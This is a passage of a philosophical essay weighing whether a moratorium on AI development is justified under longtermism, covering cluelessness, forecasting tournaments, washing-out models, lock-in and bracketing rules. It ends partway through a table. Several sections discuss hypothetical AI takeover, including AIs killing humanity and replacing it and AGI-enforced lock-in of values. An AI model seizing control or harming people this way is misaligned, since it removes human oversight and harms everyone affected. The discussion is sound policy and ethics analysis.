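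A medieval peasant could do nothing that would reliably improve life thousands of years later. Friederich accepts that people today may be in a special position, either because the risk of extinction is unusually high or because AI could lock in civilisation's values for a very long time. If so, a focus on the far future is at least defensible. But he doubts that it lets anyone escape complex cluelessness, since attempts to prevent a catastrophe can easily backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals may weaken retaliation, making a first strike more attractive and war more likely. A safety-minded AI company that races to stay ahead of careless rivals may create dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it.

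Friederich thinks such tangles are typical of work on existential risk. His examples show that good intentions are not enough, but not that success and failure are equally likely, or that nobody can estimate the difference. He himself says that a person may tentatively expect one option to be better while remaining very unsure how to weigh the reasons. A moratorium raises at least one of his worries, because its effects depend on how rival companies and states react, and their reactions may undo what it was meant to achieve. The effects of speeding up AI depend on the same reactions, so this uncertainty doesn't support acceleration either.

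His defence of near-term charity is also hard to apply to AI. Researchers can check whether a health programme has harmful side effects by looking at places where it has already run. No government has halted the development of superintelligence, so there is no similar record to check.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The reasons given so far on each side are ones that people can name, but people deciding about AI today may be missing some of the most important ones. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably have missed the enormous value of making the scientific revolution happen sooner.

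*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out considerations we don't know about. It also mentions that aliens may exist, and that their future might depend on whether a civilisation from Earth spreads through space.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that ordinary expected-value reasoning can handle unforeseen possibilities. A decision-maker can include a catch-all for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still act rationally on what they know. Their assessment of the known options isn't irrational just because better ones may exist. Kollin and colleagues, however, think any precise probability for such a catch-all would be arbitrary.

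The value of each option under the catch-all matters as much as the catch-all's probability. One could argue that we have no reason to expect a moratorium to turn out better or worse than no moratorium if something unimagined proved decisive, so the unknown possibilities cancel. Friederich describes a traveller at a fork in the road who must catch a boat and has no idea which way the harbour lies. Her choice matters greatly, and for predictable reasons, but she has no more reason to take one road than the other. If unimagined possibilities are like this, they add nothing to the case for or against a moratorium.

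A defender of credal sets can reply that the fork is a poor model. The traveller knows there are two roads and that one leads to the harbour, whereas a decision-maker facing the catch-all does not know what the possibilities are or how to divide them up. The principle of indifference works worst in such cases. The dispute is therefore about whether complete ignorance should produce equal probabilities or a wide range of them, and philosophers have not settled it.

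### Whether any reasonable estimate makes AI safety work worthless

Greaves and MacAskill also reply to the charge that longtermists merely choose numbers that suit them. They work out how pessimistic someone would have to be for work on AI safety to do less good than malaria nets. Suppose that only 10<sup>14</sup> future people are expected, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by only 0.001% of itself. The spending would save

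10<sup>14</sup> × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives,

or 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable, and hold that no reasonable credal set would contain it, though they acknowledge that the matter is contentious.

The calculation assumes that the money does at least some good. If it slightly raised the risk instead, every additional future person would make the loss greater. The case for spending therefore depends on whether any reasonable probability assignment makes the expected effect negative. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. But someone who uses a credal set need not insist on this, only that the evidence does not rule it out, and Mogensen argues that there is no good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk achieve their ultimate aims.

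Greaves and MacAskill's reply is more convincing for safety research than for a moratorium. A grant to study how AI systems make decisions might speed up dangerous development, but it would not drive research abroad or require international inspections, as a moratorium might. Someone could therefore accept their reply about the grant and still be clueless about the moratorium.

### How well people forecast over decades

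Researchers can measure how quickly predictions get worse, which the philosophical arguments leave open. Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had given probabilities that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even in short-range forecasts. The study chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so its results may overstate the accuracy of long-range forecasting in general. Still, they are evidence against the idea that all foresight disappears after some fixed number of years.

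*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a tournament on extinction risks that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts first alone and then in teams that tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument brought the two groups' forecasts little closer.

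Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the institute has checked the short-range ones. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covered 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July of that year. The institute found no relation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of extinction risk. These results therefore help little in choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

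No study of this kind can directly test a claim about a billion years, since 25 years is one 40-millionth of that time. But a longtermist needs only to estimate how a moratorium would change the probability of some event in the next few decades, and to show that the event would matter for very long afterwards. The forecasting evidence bears on the first step and is discouraging. Two groups with similar records differed about eightfold on the size of the risk, and the effect of a moratorium on that risk is harder to estimate than the risk itself. The same evidence should also make Barnett less confident about AI's near-term benefits, because people who misjudged AI's progress over three years may also misjudge when it will cure diseases.

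AI could make forecasting even harder. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's essay, suggests that how far ahead people can predict depends on how much the world changes in the meantime, and only indirectly on the number of years. If the world economy began to grow ten times as fast, he would expect people to be able to predict a given topic only a few years ahead instead of, say, a few decades. On this view, some of what Barnett calls near-term effects would also be unpredictable.

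### Broad outcomes and fine details

Charlie Guthmann, another commenter on the essay, objects that how clueless we are depends on the question. Someone who had only seen what a rainforest looks like could not name the animals in it, but could guess that they eat and drink. Someone five million years ago, told that humans would one day exist, could not have predicted much about chimpanzees' lives. They might have predicted that humans would become dominant and, less confidently, that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

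Guthmann knows the outcome, which makes the prediction look easier than it would have been. But the general point is sound. Physicists can predict that a cup of hot tea will cool even though they cannot track each of its molecules.

For a decision about a moratorium, the relevant long-run prediction is what difference the moratorium would make. It is easy to foresee that extinction would be permanent, but much harder to tell whether a ten-year halt would make extinction less likely. Anyone who accepts Barnett's claim about replacement would also have to predict whether the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours.

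## Whether the effects of a delay last or fade

Barnett thinks a moratorium could change the next century a great deal but would probably make no difference to the world a billion years from now. He argues that anyone who defends delay on the basis of its long-run effects has to show that it would permanently and predictably set the world on a better course.

### Washing out and lock-in

Let S be some feature of the world, such as the existence of a civilisation, and let

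D(t) = P(S at time t, given a moratorium) − P(S at time t, given none).

The moratorium's effect on S washes out if D(t) shrinks towards zero over time. For example, kicking over a sandcastle changes the beach only until the next high tide, which would have flattened the sandcastle anyway.

According to Harris's *Summary* of his work on the scope of longtermism, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes two reasons why an action's effects can stop mattering to a decision: they may not persist, or they may persist in ways that nobody can predict. Thorstad uses "washing out" only for the second case, but Barnett uses it for both. D(t) also covers both, if its probabilities are the ones the evidence supports. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, adds that the stakes may rise as predictability falls, so near-term effects matter most only if predictability falls fast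 enough.

Lock-in is the opposite of washing out. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023). A feature is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Extinction is one example. The world can also keep changing after lock-in. If one country came to dominate the world, its laws might change many times, but the range of possible futures could still be permanently narrower.

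### A model of fading effects

Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, works out how long an effect must last to outweigh a near-term benefit. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on dangerous pandemics would make it slightly more likely that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and he measures how long the effect lasts from that point.

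Later events can cancel this gain. A war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. If such "nullifying events" occur at an average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>. At a rate of one per thousand years, the original difference has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand.

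If humanity never leaves Earth, the expected value of the research is

EV = p × v × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> e<sup>−rt</sup> dt ≈ p × v ÷ r.

Here p is the increase in the probability that civilisation exists when the clock starts, v is the value of one year of civilisation on Earth, and T is when Earth becomes uninhabitable. The approximation holds if a nullifying event is likely well before T. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion healthy years and T at 500 million years. For p he uses 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, which he considers far too pessimistic. He gets it by supposing that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and taking the share of that work that $1 million would buy.

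If humanity settles other stars, there is more value to protect as time goes on:

EV = p × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> (v + w × n(t)) e<sup>−rt</sup> dt,

where n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t and w is the yearly value of each. Settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so n(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. Each star supports 300 million people, and T is now 100 trillion years, when the last stars burn out.

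| Nullifying events per year | Value of the research if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The values are multiples of what the health programmes achieve, so the research is the better choice wherever the value exceeds 1. This happens when r is below 0.000135 (one event in about 7,400 years) if people settle the stars, or below 0.000000012 (one event in about 83 million years) if they don't.

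Nobody knows r, but the value rises so steeply as r falls that even a small chance of a very low rate can account for most of the expected value. Tarsney shows that the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars and, given settlement, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million. He is uneasy about this because the decision then depends on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits.

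The case for a moratorium need not depend on such tiny probabilities, because a moratorium might change the risk by far more than a $1 million grant could. Suppose that one year's delay makes it 0.1 percentage points more likely that a civilisation exists in a thousand years, but causes 62 million deaths, each losing the 30 healthy years that Tarsney assumes, for a total of 1.86 billion healthy years. Even if humanity stays on Earth, the long-run gain exceeds this loss as long as nullifying events happen less than once every 310 years or so. However, this calculation assumes that an AI catastrophe would leave no civilisation behind.

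### The replacement premise

Barnett rejects that assumption. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a lifeless or barely habitable planet, but an AI that did so would survive and probably build its own civilisation, which might spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but it probably wouldn't leave the future without a civilisation. In Tarsney's terms, the replacement that nullifies the loss would arrive with the catastrophe.

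Even if an asteroid wiped out humanity, another civilisation might eventually take its place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Preventing extinction would then be worth only a quarter as much as it first seems, provided the replacements were as good as we are. MacAskill also agrees with Barnett that an AI takeover is bad in the long run only if the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours.

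Some AI catastrophes would leave no AIs to replace humans. Toby Tremlett, commenting on Barnett's essay, points out that people could misuse AI to make biological weapons before AI systems can look after themselves. If such a weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop running. This is a sound objection to the premise as a general claim, though Tremlett considers such an extinction unlikely. The risk is also a reason to restrict AI's help with dangerous pathogens, which a government could do without halting the rest of AI development.

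Another objection is that AIs might not be conscious. The universe could then be full of ingenious machines with nobody to enjoy any of it, which Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that this assumes, without justification, that living tissue has a special quality that computers cannot reproduce. But even a modest chance that AIs lack consciousness matters. If there is an 80% chance that they would have lives as good as ours and a 20% chance that they would feel nothing, replacing humans with them would lose a fifth of the future's expected value. A fifth of Bostrom's 10<sup>23</sup> lives is still an enormous loss. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, adds that AI minds could be much stranger than Barnett supposes. They might have only brief bursts of experience, some agonising, and never build anything like a civilisation.

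The AIs could also be conscious and have terrible values. Charlie Guthmann writes that dying would not make a person's values disappear, and would prefer that the 10<sup>23</sup> future lives not be "horrifically tortured". If an AI had just killed eight billion people, that would be some evidence of how it might treat the minds it went on to create, but only weak evidence, because it might be ruthless towards rivals and kind to its own creations. A human future would not necessarily be good either, given how badly humans have treated other animals.

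### Whether stopping a takeover only postpones it

In a comment on Barnett's essay, Denkenberger argued that long-run consequences can be ignored only if the AIs' future would be worth the same as a human one to within one part in a billion. Some people expect the AIs' future to be better and many more expect it to be worse, but an exact tie is extremely unlikely. The difference in value is therefore probably enormous, but its size gives no guidance to someone who is clueless about which future is better.

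Barnett replied on a different point, saying the calculation assumed that preventing a takeover now would keep humans in control for billions of years. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control later anyway, so prevention would only delay the loss. That delay might be long by human standards but very short by astronomical ones.

Denkenberger accepted that humanity will probably lose control eventually, but replied that Barnett was treating this as certain. If the probability is 99%, or even 99.9999999%, the stakes are still astronomical. To see why, suppose that stopping a takeover buys 10 more centuries of human control with probability 99%, and 10 million centuries with probability 1%. The expected gain is

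0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 ≈ 100,000 centuries.

Almost all of this comes from the unlikely outcome. Lasting control would add no more than the ten centuries do only if its chance were about one in a million or lower. At one in a billion, the chance implied by Denkenberger's more extreme figure, it would add one year. The stakes would then be astronomical only if the future were also very populous. For instance, a billionth of 10<sup>23</sup> lives is 10<sup>14</sup> lives.

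The 100,000 centuries are the length of time that human control lasts. Their value is that length multiplied by how much better a century of human control is than a century of AI control. If human control is worse, the result is an enormous loss.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad has a related reason to doubt the astronomical stakes. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. (This r is a rate per century, and it covers only extinction.) The expected value of the future is then

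V = v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the value of the future rises by exactly

f × v.

Eliminating this century's risk completely is therefore worth only one century, however high the risk was, because humanity would still face the next century's risk. Making later centuries more valuable raises the value of reducing risk, but by less than one might expect when the risk is high. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk per century is 20%, but about 5 million when it is 0.02%. People who think existential risk is very high often say that reducing it matters more than anything else, but these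 two beliefs are hard to reconcile if the risk stays high.

Future generations still matter in Thorstad's simple model. In Barnett's example, a ten-year moratorium lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If r is 20%, one point is a twentieth of this century's risk, so the gain is a twentieth of a century, or five years of civilisation. At 6 billion healthy years per year, that is 30 billion healthy years. The delay would lose 620 million lives, or 18.6 billion healthy years at 30 each. The moratorium is therefore narrowly worthwhile, whereas it clearly fails if only existing people count. The result would change if the people saved by AI could expect to live for centuries, or if the AIs' civilisation were as good as ours. The benefit of lowering the risk is large in this model but no longer astronomical, and the losses from delay can outweigh it.

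What Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis would avoid this problem. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks the evidence for it is poor. Tarsney calls it plausible but highly speculative, and notes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of today's gravest risks. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but perhaps not from a hostile superintelligence.

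Eric Schwitzgebel argues similarly in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that even if an action is more likely to do good than harm a billion years from now, the chance of the good result is negligible because the chance of an event nullifying it compounds over time. If the rate of such events is known and steady, he is right unless it is extremely low. But the rate is uncertain, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 10% per century and a 1% chance that it drops to one in 10 million, humanity would last about 10 centuries in the first case and 10 million in the second, giving the same expected 100,000 centuries as before. The same reply therefore applies to Thorstad's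 and Barnett's doubts, and it depends on whether a probability like that 1% is reasonable.

### How AI could make a difference permanent

History seems to count against a regime lasting extremely long, since no government has lasted even 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues say past regimes fell because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or soldiers or officials rebelled. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, could remove each of these causes.

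A world government that wanted to preserve its constitution could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, then store copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Digital error correction would keep the copies accurate for millions of years. AI soldiers and police could not age or defect. If the working systems started to drift from their original aims as they learned, the government could restart an untouched copy and ask it to judge. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

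Finnveden and colleagues think that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and they give at least a 20% probability that a society could remain stable for trillions of years. These claims are about what is feasible, much more than about what people will actually do. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that someone has solved the problem of giving AI the intended goals. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this century may be the most important ever, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

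MacAskill argues that rulers would not need all this technology at first. A government that can secure its power for 10 years may use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is his personal judgement, but it is plausible that rulers would extend their power in this way, because people with power usually try to keep it.

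Lock-in also weakens Barnett's point that humans will eventually lose control. AIs could run everything and still follow a constitution that people had written, so what people valued would last even after they gave up day-to-day control. A delay that improved the terms of the handover could then matter long after the handover.

Such differences could still disappear. Finnveden and colleagues accept that civilisations which keep thinking seriously about ethics might reach similar conclusions from very different starting points. If human and AI civilisations both did so, it would matter less which one came first. Tarsney expects reforms of institutions and values to have less lasting effects than preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if nobody does so now.

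### Whether anyone can know the 1%

No record of past civilisations could show that the chance of lasting human control is 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%. But if the evidence allows anything from one in 100,000 to 5%, the expected gain in the example runs from about 110 centuries to about 500,000 centuries, so the rescue is valuable throughout that range as long as human control is better than AI control. To avoid this conclusion, Barnett would need the evidence to allow probabilities very close to zero. That is hard to defend, because research on lock-in describes a way for control to last that breaks no known law of nature.

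Whether a moratorium's effects would be good or bad is harder to establish, because there are still reasons on both sides. If effects can be permanent, the benefits of extra safety research might last for millions of centuries, but so might a tyranny that grew out of the state's new enforcement powers. A critic of longtermism can therefore accept that a moratorium's effects might last forever and still deny that anyone knows whether they would be good.

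## Setting aside the consequences one cannot assess

A critic who thinks nobody knows whether a moratorium would improve the far future still has to decide whether to support one. Barnett would decide by the near-term effects. Kollin and colleagues propose a rule called bracketing that might justify this. Under this rule, one decides by the consequences one can assess and leaves out those about which one is clueless. The idea is close to common sense, and their contribution is to make it exact enough to test.

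### How an unknown effect swamps the sum

Their main example is Mogensen's choice between a charity that distributes malaria nets and one that grants wishes to sick children. They reduce it to three beneficiaries: a child whom the nets would save, a sick child who would get a wish, and future generations, counted as a single beneficiary. Saving lives might increase the population and make it more likely that the world runs out of resources, which would be terrible for future generations.

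| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future generations, if resources run out | Future generations, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malaria nets** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| **Wishes** | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for wishes, the probability that resources run out is 30%, and the expected total is

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

If the donor pays for nets, the evidence allows any probability *p* from 30% to 80%, and the expected total is

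10 + *p* × (−100) + (1 − *p*) × 50 = 60 − 150*p*,

which runs from 15 down to −60. The nets come out ahead if *p* is below 36% and behind if it is above. Since the credal set contains probabilities of both kinds, neither option is better.

If we count only the two children, the nets are ahead by 10 to 1. But the total for the nets can vary by 75 points, which is much more than that lead of 9. Saving the child would have to be worth more than 76 for the nets to come out ahead on every probability in the range, so even a value of 50 would not settle the choice.

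The published figures need a small repair before bracketing can work on them. Kollin and colleagues want the donor to be clueless about which charity is better for future generations. But on their figures, resources are always at least as likely to run out with the nets as with the wishes. The nets can therefore only leave the future equally well off or worse off, so the wishes are better for it by the paper's own definition. Letting *p* go as low as 20% fixes this, because the nets might then turn out better or worse for the future. Their total now runs from 30 to −60, so there is still no overall verdict. Kollin and colleagues say the specific numbers are largely unimportant.

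### Two ways of bracketing

Bottom-up bracketing starts with single beneficiaries:

1. Compare the options for each beneficiary separately, on every probability assignment in the credal set.
2. Set aside every beneficiary for whom the assignments conflict.
3. Add up the expected value for everyone who remains, and choose the option with the higher total. If the assignments conflict about this total, there is no verdict.

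The nets are better for the first child, and the wish is better for the second. The donor is clueless about the effects on future generations and sets them aside. That leaves 10 in favor of the nets and 1 in favor of the wish, so the donor should buy nets.

Top-down bracketing starts with groups:

1. Find every group of beneficiaries, from one person up to everybody, for whom the assignments do not conflict about the group's total.
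2. Keep only the groups that could not take in anyone else without a conflict arising.
3. Choose an option if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. If one group does better under the first option and another under the second, there is no verdict.

In the example, the donor can compare the charities for the first child, for the second child, and for the two together. Adding future generations to any of these groups produces a conflict. The second step therefore leaves only the pair of children, and the donor should again buy nets.

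Both rules rest on the idea that not knowing how a choice will affect some people does not cancel a reason to help others. Clifton (2025) had already suggested in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* that decision theory should look more closely at how reasons enter into choices, and gave the suffering that a donation can be expected to avert as an example of a reason to donate. Bracketing is therefore an alternative to maximising expected value rather than a quicker way to approximate it.

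### Choosing an option that is worse whatever happens

The two rules can disagree, as in this story adapted from a case by Kollin and colleagues. A sealed envelope contains either Ben's name or Cara's, and nobody has any idea which, so the probability of either name could be anything from 0 to 100%. Option A gives 1 unit of benefit to Ann and 10 to whichever of Ben and Cara is not named in the envelope. Option B gives 20 units to the one who is named.

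| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, if the name is Cara's** | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| **B, if the name is Cara's** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **A, if the name is Ben's** | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| **B, if the name is Ben's** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option A is better for Ben only if the probability that the envelope names Cara is above two thirds, and better for Cara only if that probability is below one third. The donor is clueless about which option is better for either of them. Under the bottom-up rule, the donor sets both aside, considers only Ann and chooses A, although B does 9 units more good whichever name is inside. Under the top-down rule, the donor considers all three people together and chooses B, which is certainly better for them as a group. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule because it never contradicts an ordinary expected-value comparison when that comparison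 has an answer.

An entrant writing as Impartial Partially defended the bottom-up rule in an essay that shared second place in a contest on cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Clifton, Mogensen and Anthony Di Giovanni, another author of the bracketing paper. Impartial Partially argues that reasons to help come from individual people. Ann would object to B, whereas neither Ben nor Cara has grounds to object to either option, given what the donor knows. It seems wrong to overrule the only person with an objection for the sake of a total that is no particular person's welfare.

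Mogensen was not entirely convinced. Suppose we call whoever would receive 20 units under B "Twiggy". In the story, this is the person named in the envelope. Option A is certainly worse for Twiggy, so Twiggy also has a complaint, and it is much larger than Ann's. The bottom-up rule therefore leads to A if we identify people by their ordinary names, but to B if we identify them by what the envelope says. This is a serious problem for AI policy, because nobody can name the patients a future cure would save.

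### Going round in circles

Both rules can also rank options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people, in which the second person's welfare depends on whether some claim is true. The probability of that claim could again be anything from 0 to 100%.

| | First person | Second person, if the claim is true | Second person, if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2 | 2 | 10 |
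| **Y** | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| **Z** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between X and Y, the donor cannot assess which is better for the second person, and chooses X because it is better for the first. The same reasoning favours Y over Z. Between Z and X, however, the donor can assess the effects on both people. Z is better for the second by 8 or 10 units and worse for the first by only 2, so the donor chooses Z. The donor's choices therefore form a cycle, with X chosen over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

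Someone with such a ranking may accept a loss and get nothing in return. Suppose a chooser holds X and will receive up to three offers. The first is to swap X for X−, which is slightly worse for everybody. If they refuse, they can swap X for Y, and if they refuse that too, they can swap X for Z. The chooser thinks ahead. They would take Z at the last offer, so the second offer is really a choice between Y and Z, and they would take Y. The first offer is therefore a choice between X− and Y. Since X− is still better than Y for the first person, the chooser accepts it and ends up with X−, although they could have kept X by refusing every offer.

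Kollin and colleagues reply that a decision-maker should first rule out any plan that fails ordinary expected-value comparisons, and use bracketing only to choose among the rest. Accepting X− fails because holding out for Z has a higher expected total on every probability assignment. Keeping X to the end also fails, because it means turning down Z at the last offer. This leaves the plans that end in Y and in Z, and bracketing favours Y, so the person never ends up with X−.

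The reply works, but the person ends up with Y, although a direct comparison by bracketing would rank X− above it. Kollin and colleagues are also not confident that they have found the best way to extend the rule to a series of choices. Their version may fail to recommend gathering information that would let a decision-maker assess more of the consequences. This is a significant gap for AI policy, because one reason to pause is to learn more about the risk.

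The circle causes less trouble when someone chooses only once. Kollin and colleagues suggest excluding an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. In a choice among X, Y, Z and X−, this excludes X− and permits the other three. They add that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose, so it need not imply that X is a better outcome than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

### An unresolved comparison is not a tie

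The philosopher Brian Hedden has an objection that applies even when there is no circle. If two options are exactly equal for one person, a small benefit to someone else breaks the tie, but it need not decide anything if the comparison for the first person is unresolved. Similarly, if each side of a pair of scales holds a crate of unknown weight, adding an apple to one side gives no reason to expect that side to go down.

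Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes what it sets out to prove, because Hedden takes for granted that unresolved effects should be weighed, and bracketing is the proposal to leave them out. This reply is fair, but it shows only that Hedden has not refuted bracketing. Kollin and colleagues accept that they still have to justify it. Their main justification is that it gives the intuitive answer in cases like the one about the nets. Someone who doesn't share that intuition, or who explains it in another way, has little reason to accept the rule.

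Even someone who accepts setting aside the consequences they cannot assess may wonder how much weight the resulting verdicts deserve. Di Giovanni compares two donors. The first knows that the far-future effects of buying bed nets balance out in expectation, while the second has no idea how they balance. Di Giovanni thinks both have some reason to buy nets, but that the second donor's reason is weaker. Impartial Partially replies that we do not discount near-term benefits this way under ordinary risk. If a fair coin toss decided whether a rescue would later do astronomical good or astronomical harm, the actual effect would be enormous either way, yet the life saved would count in full.

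The coin case is not quite the same, however, because the rescuer knows that the odds are even. The second donor has to admit that buying nets does great harm overall on some reasonable probabilities. It therefore makes sense to give the bracketed verdict somewhat less weight when it conflicts with another consideration, such as a law, a promise or another moral theory.

### What counts as a beneficiary

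Bracketing also depends on how we divide up the world's welfare. The obvious way is by person. Almost any large policy changes who will be born, so some happy people will exist only if there is a moratorium, and others only if there is none. If a happy life is better for someone than never existing, the moratorium is better for the first group and worse for the second. A decision-maker can assess each group by itself, so the top-down rule sets neither group aside, and they conflict. The far future then blocks a verdict, which is the problem bracketing was supposed to prevent.

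Dividing welfare by place and time avoids this. In the year 5000, the region that is now Lisbon may contain happy people with or without a moratorium, though probably different ones, and nobody can tell which policy is better for whoever lives there. The decision-maker can therefore set the whole region aside. But a region of space and time does not seem to matter morally in itself. In presenting the theory online, Clifton called the choice of units a trade-off between those that make moral sense and those that give the intuitive answers.

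A third possibility is to use moments or stretches of people's lives as the units. Di Giovanni finds these more plausible than whole persons as the source of our reasons to help, but they can give strange results. Suppose a doctor has no idea whether a new syrup will cure a child or kill her, but knows it tastes of strawberries. The moment of tasting is certainly better with the syrup, and the doctor is clueless about the rest of the child's life. If the doctor brackets the rest, the rule favors giving the syrup because of its taste. With whole lives as the units, the rule gives no verdict, which is much more sensible.

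Moments of life do not solve the problem of who will exist either, since a different population would live through different moments. The bottom-up essay moved Di Giovanni towards that version of the rule, but Aldred and Tremlett report that he and Clifton both doubt that the best-motivated forms of bracketing will guide action. This also weakens Barnett's position. To set the far future aside by this method, he needs to say what the units are and why they matter.

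### Bracketing moral theories

If bracketing over beneficiaries fails, bracketing over moral theories might still give some guidance. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (Di Giovanni, 2025) starts from the problem that someone who cares only about total consequences, and is clueless about them, cannot even say that kicking a puppy is wrong. The cruelty might shock a bystander into working harder on AI safety and so prevent human extinction. That story is far-fetched, but so are the opposing ones, and there may be no principled way to weigh them.

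Most people also give some weight to other moral views, such as that one should follow one's conscience. The usual way to combine views is to average their scores, weighted by how plausible each one is. But a clueless view can spoil the average. Suppose that a person gives 90% of the weight to a view on which the kick scores anything from −100 to 100, and 10% to one on which it scores −10. The average then runs from

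0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−10) = −91

to

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10) = 89,

so there is no verdict against the kick.

Di Giovanni's solution is to apply the top-down rule to views instead of beneficiaries. A view here combines a moral theory with principles for forming beliefs and making decisions. The decision-maker finds the largest groups of views that together favour one option, and follows those groups if they agree. In the example, only the second view is left, and it forbids the kick.

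The method is easiest to apply when the remaining views agree, and on a moratorium they may not. One view might forbid exposing people to a risk of death without their consent, while another might require bringing a cure to the sick as soon as possible. The result can also depend on how moral beliefs are divided into views. Di Giovanni discusses an engineer who must decide whether to report a dangerous design flaw internally or leak it to the press. If she divides her moral beliefs into two views, either choice is permissible, but if she divides the same beliefs into four, only one is.

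Someone could also give weight to a view on which a precise estimate of the far future settles what to do. The stakes on that view would be astronomical, so it might dominate all the others. Di Giovanni resists this because he thinks the reasons for such precise estimates are weak, so the large numbers they produce should not automatically count for more. He leans towards neartermism but allows that the answer may vary with the decision. Someone might, for instance, choose a career by its near-term effects, yet give a friend on an AI company's safety team the advice a longtermist would give, because doing so requires very little sacrifice.

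### A one-year pause

Suppose a government accepts top-down bracketing and is clueless about how a pause would affect the far future. It first treats everyone now alive as a single beneficiary. If, for illustration, the delayed AI would have prevented 30% of deaths, a one-year pause results in 18.6 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the pause must lower the risk of extinction by 0.23 percentage points. Whether the government should pause depends on how large a reduction the evidence allows.

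| Possible reduction in risk | Lives saved by lower risk | Net effect on people now alive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
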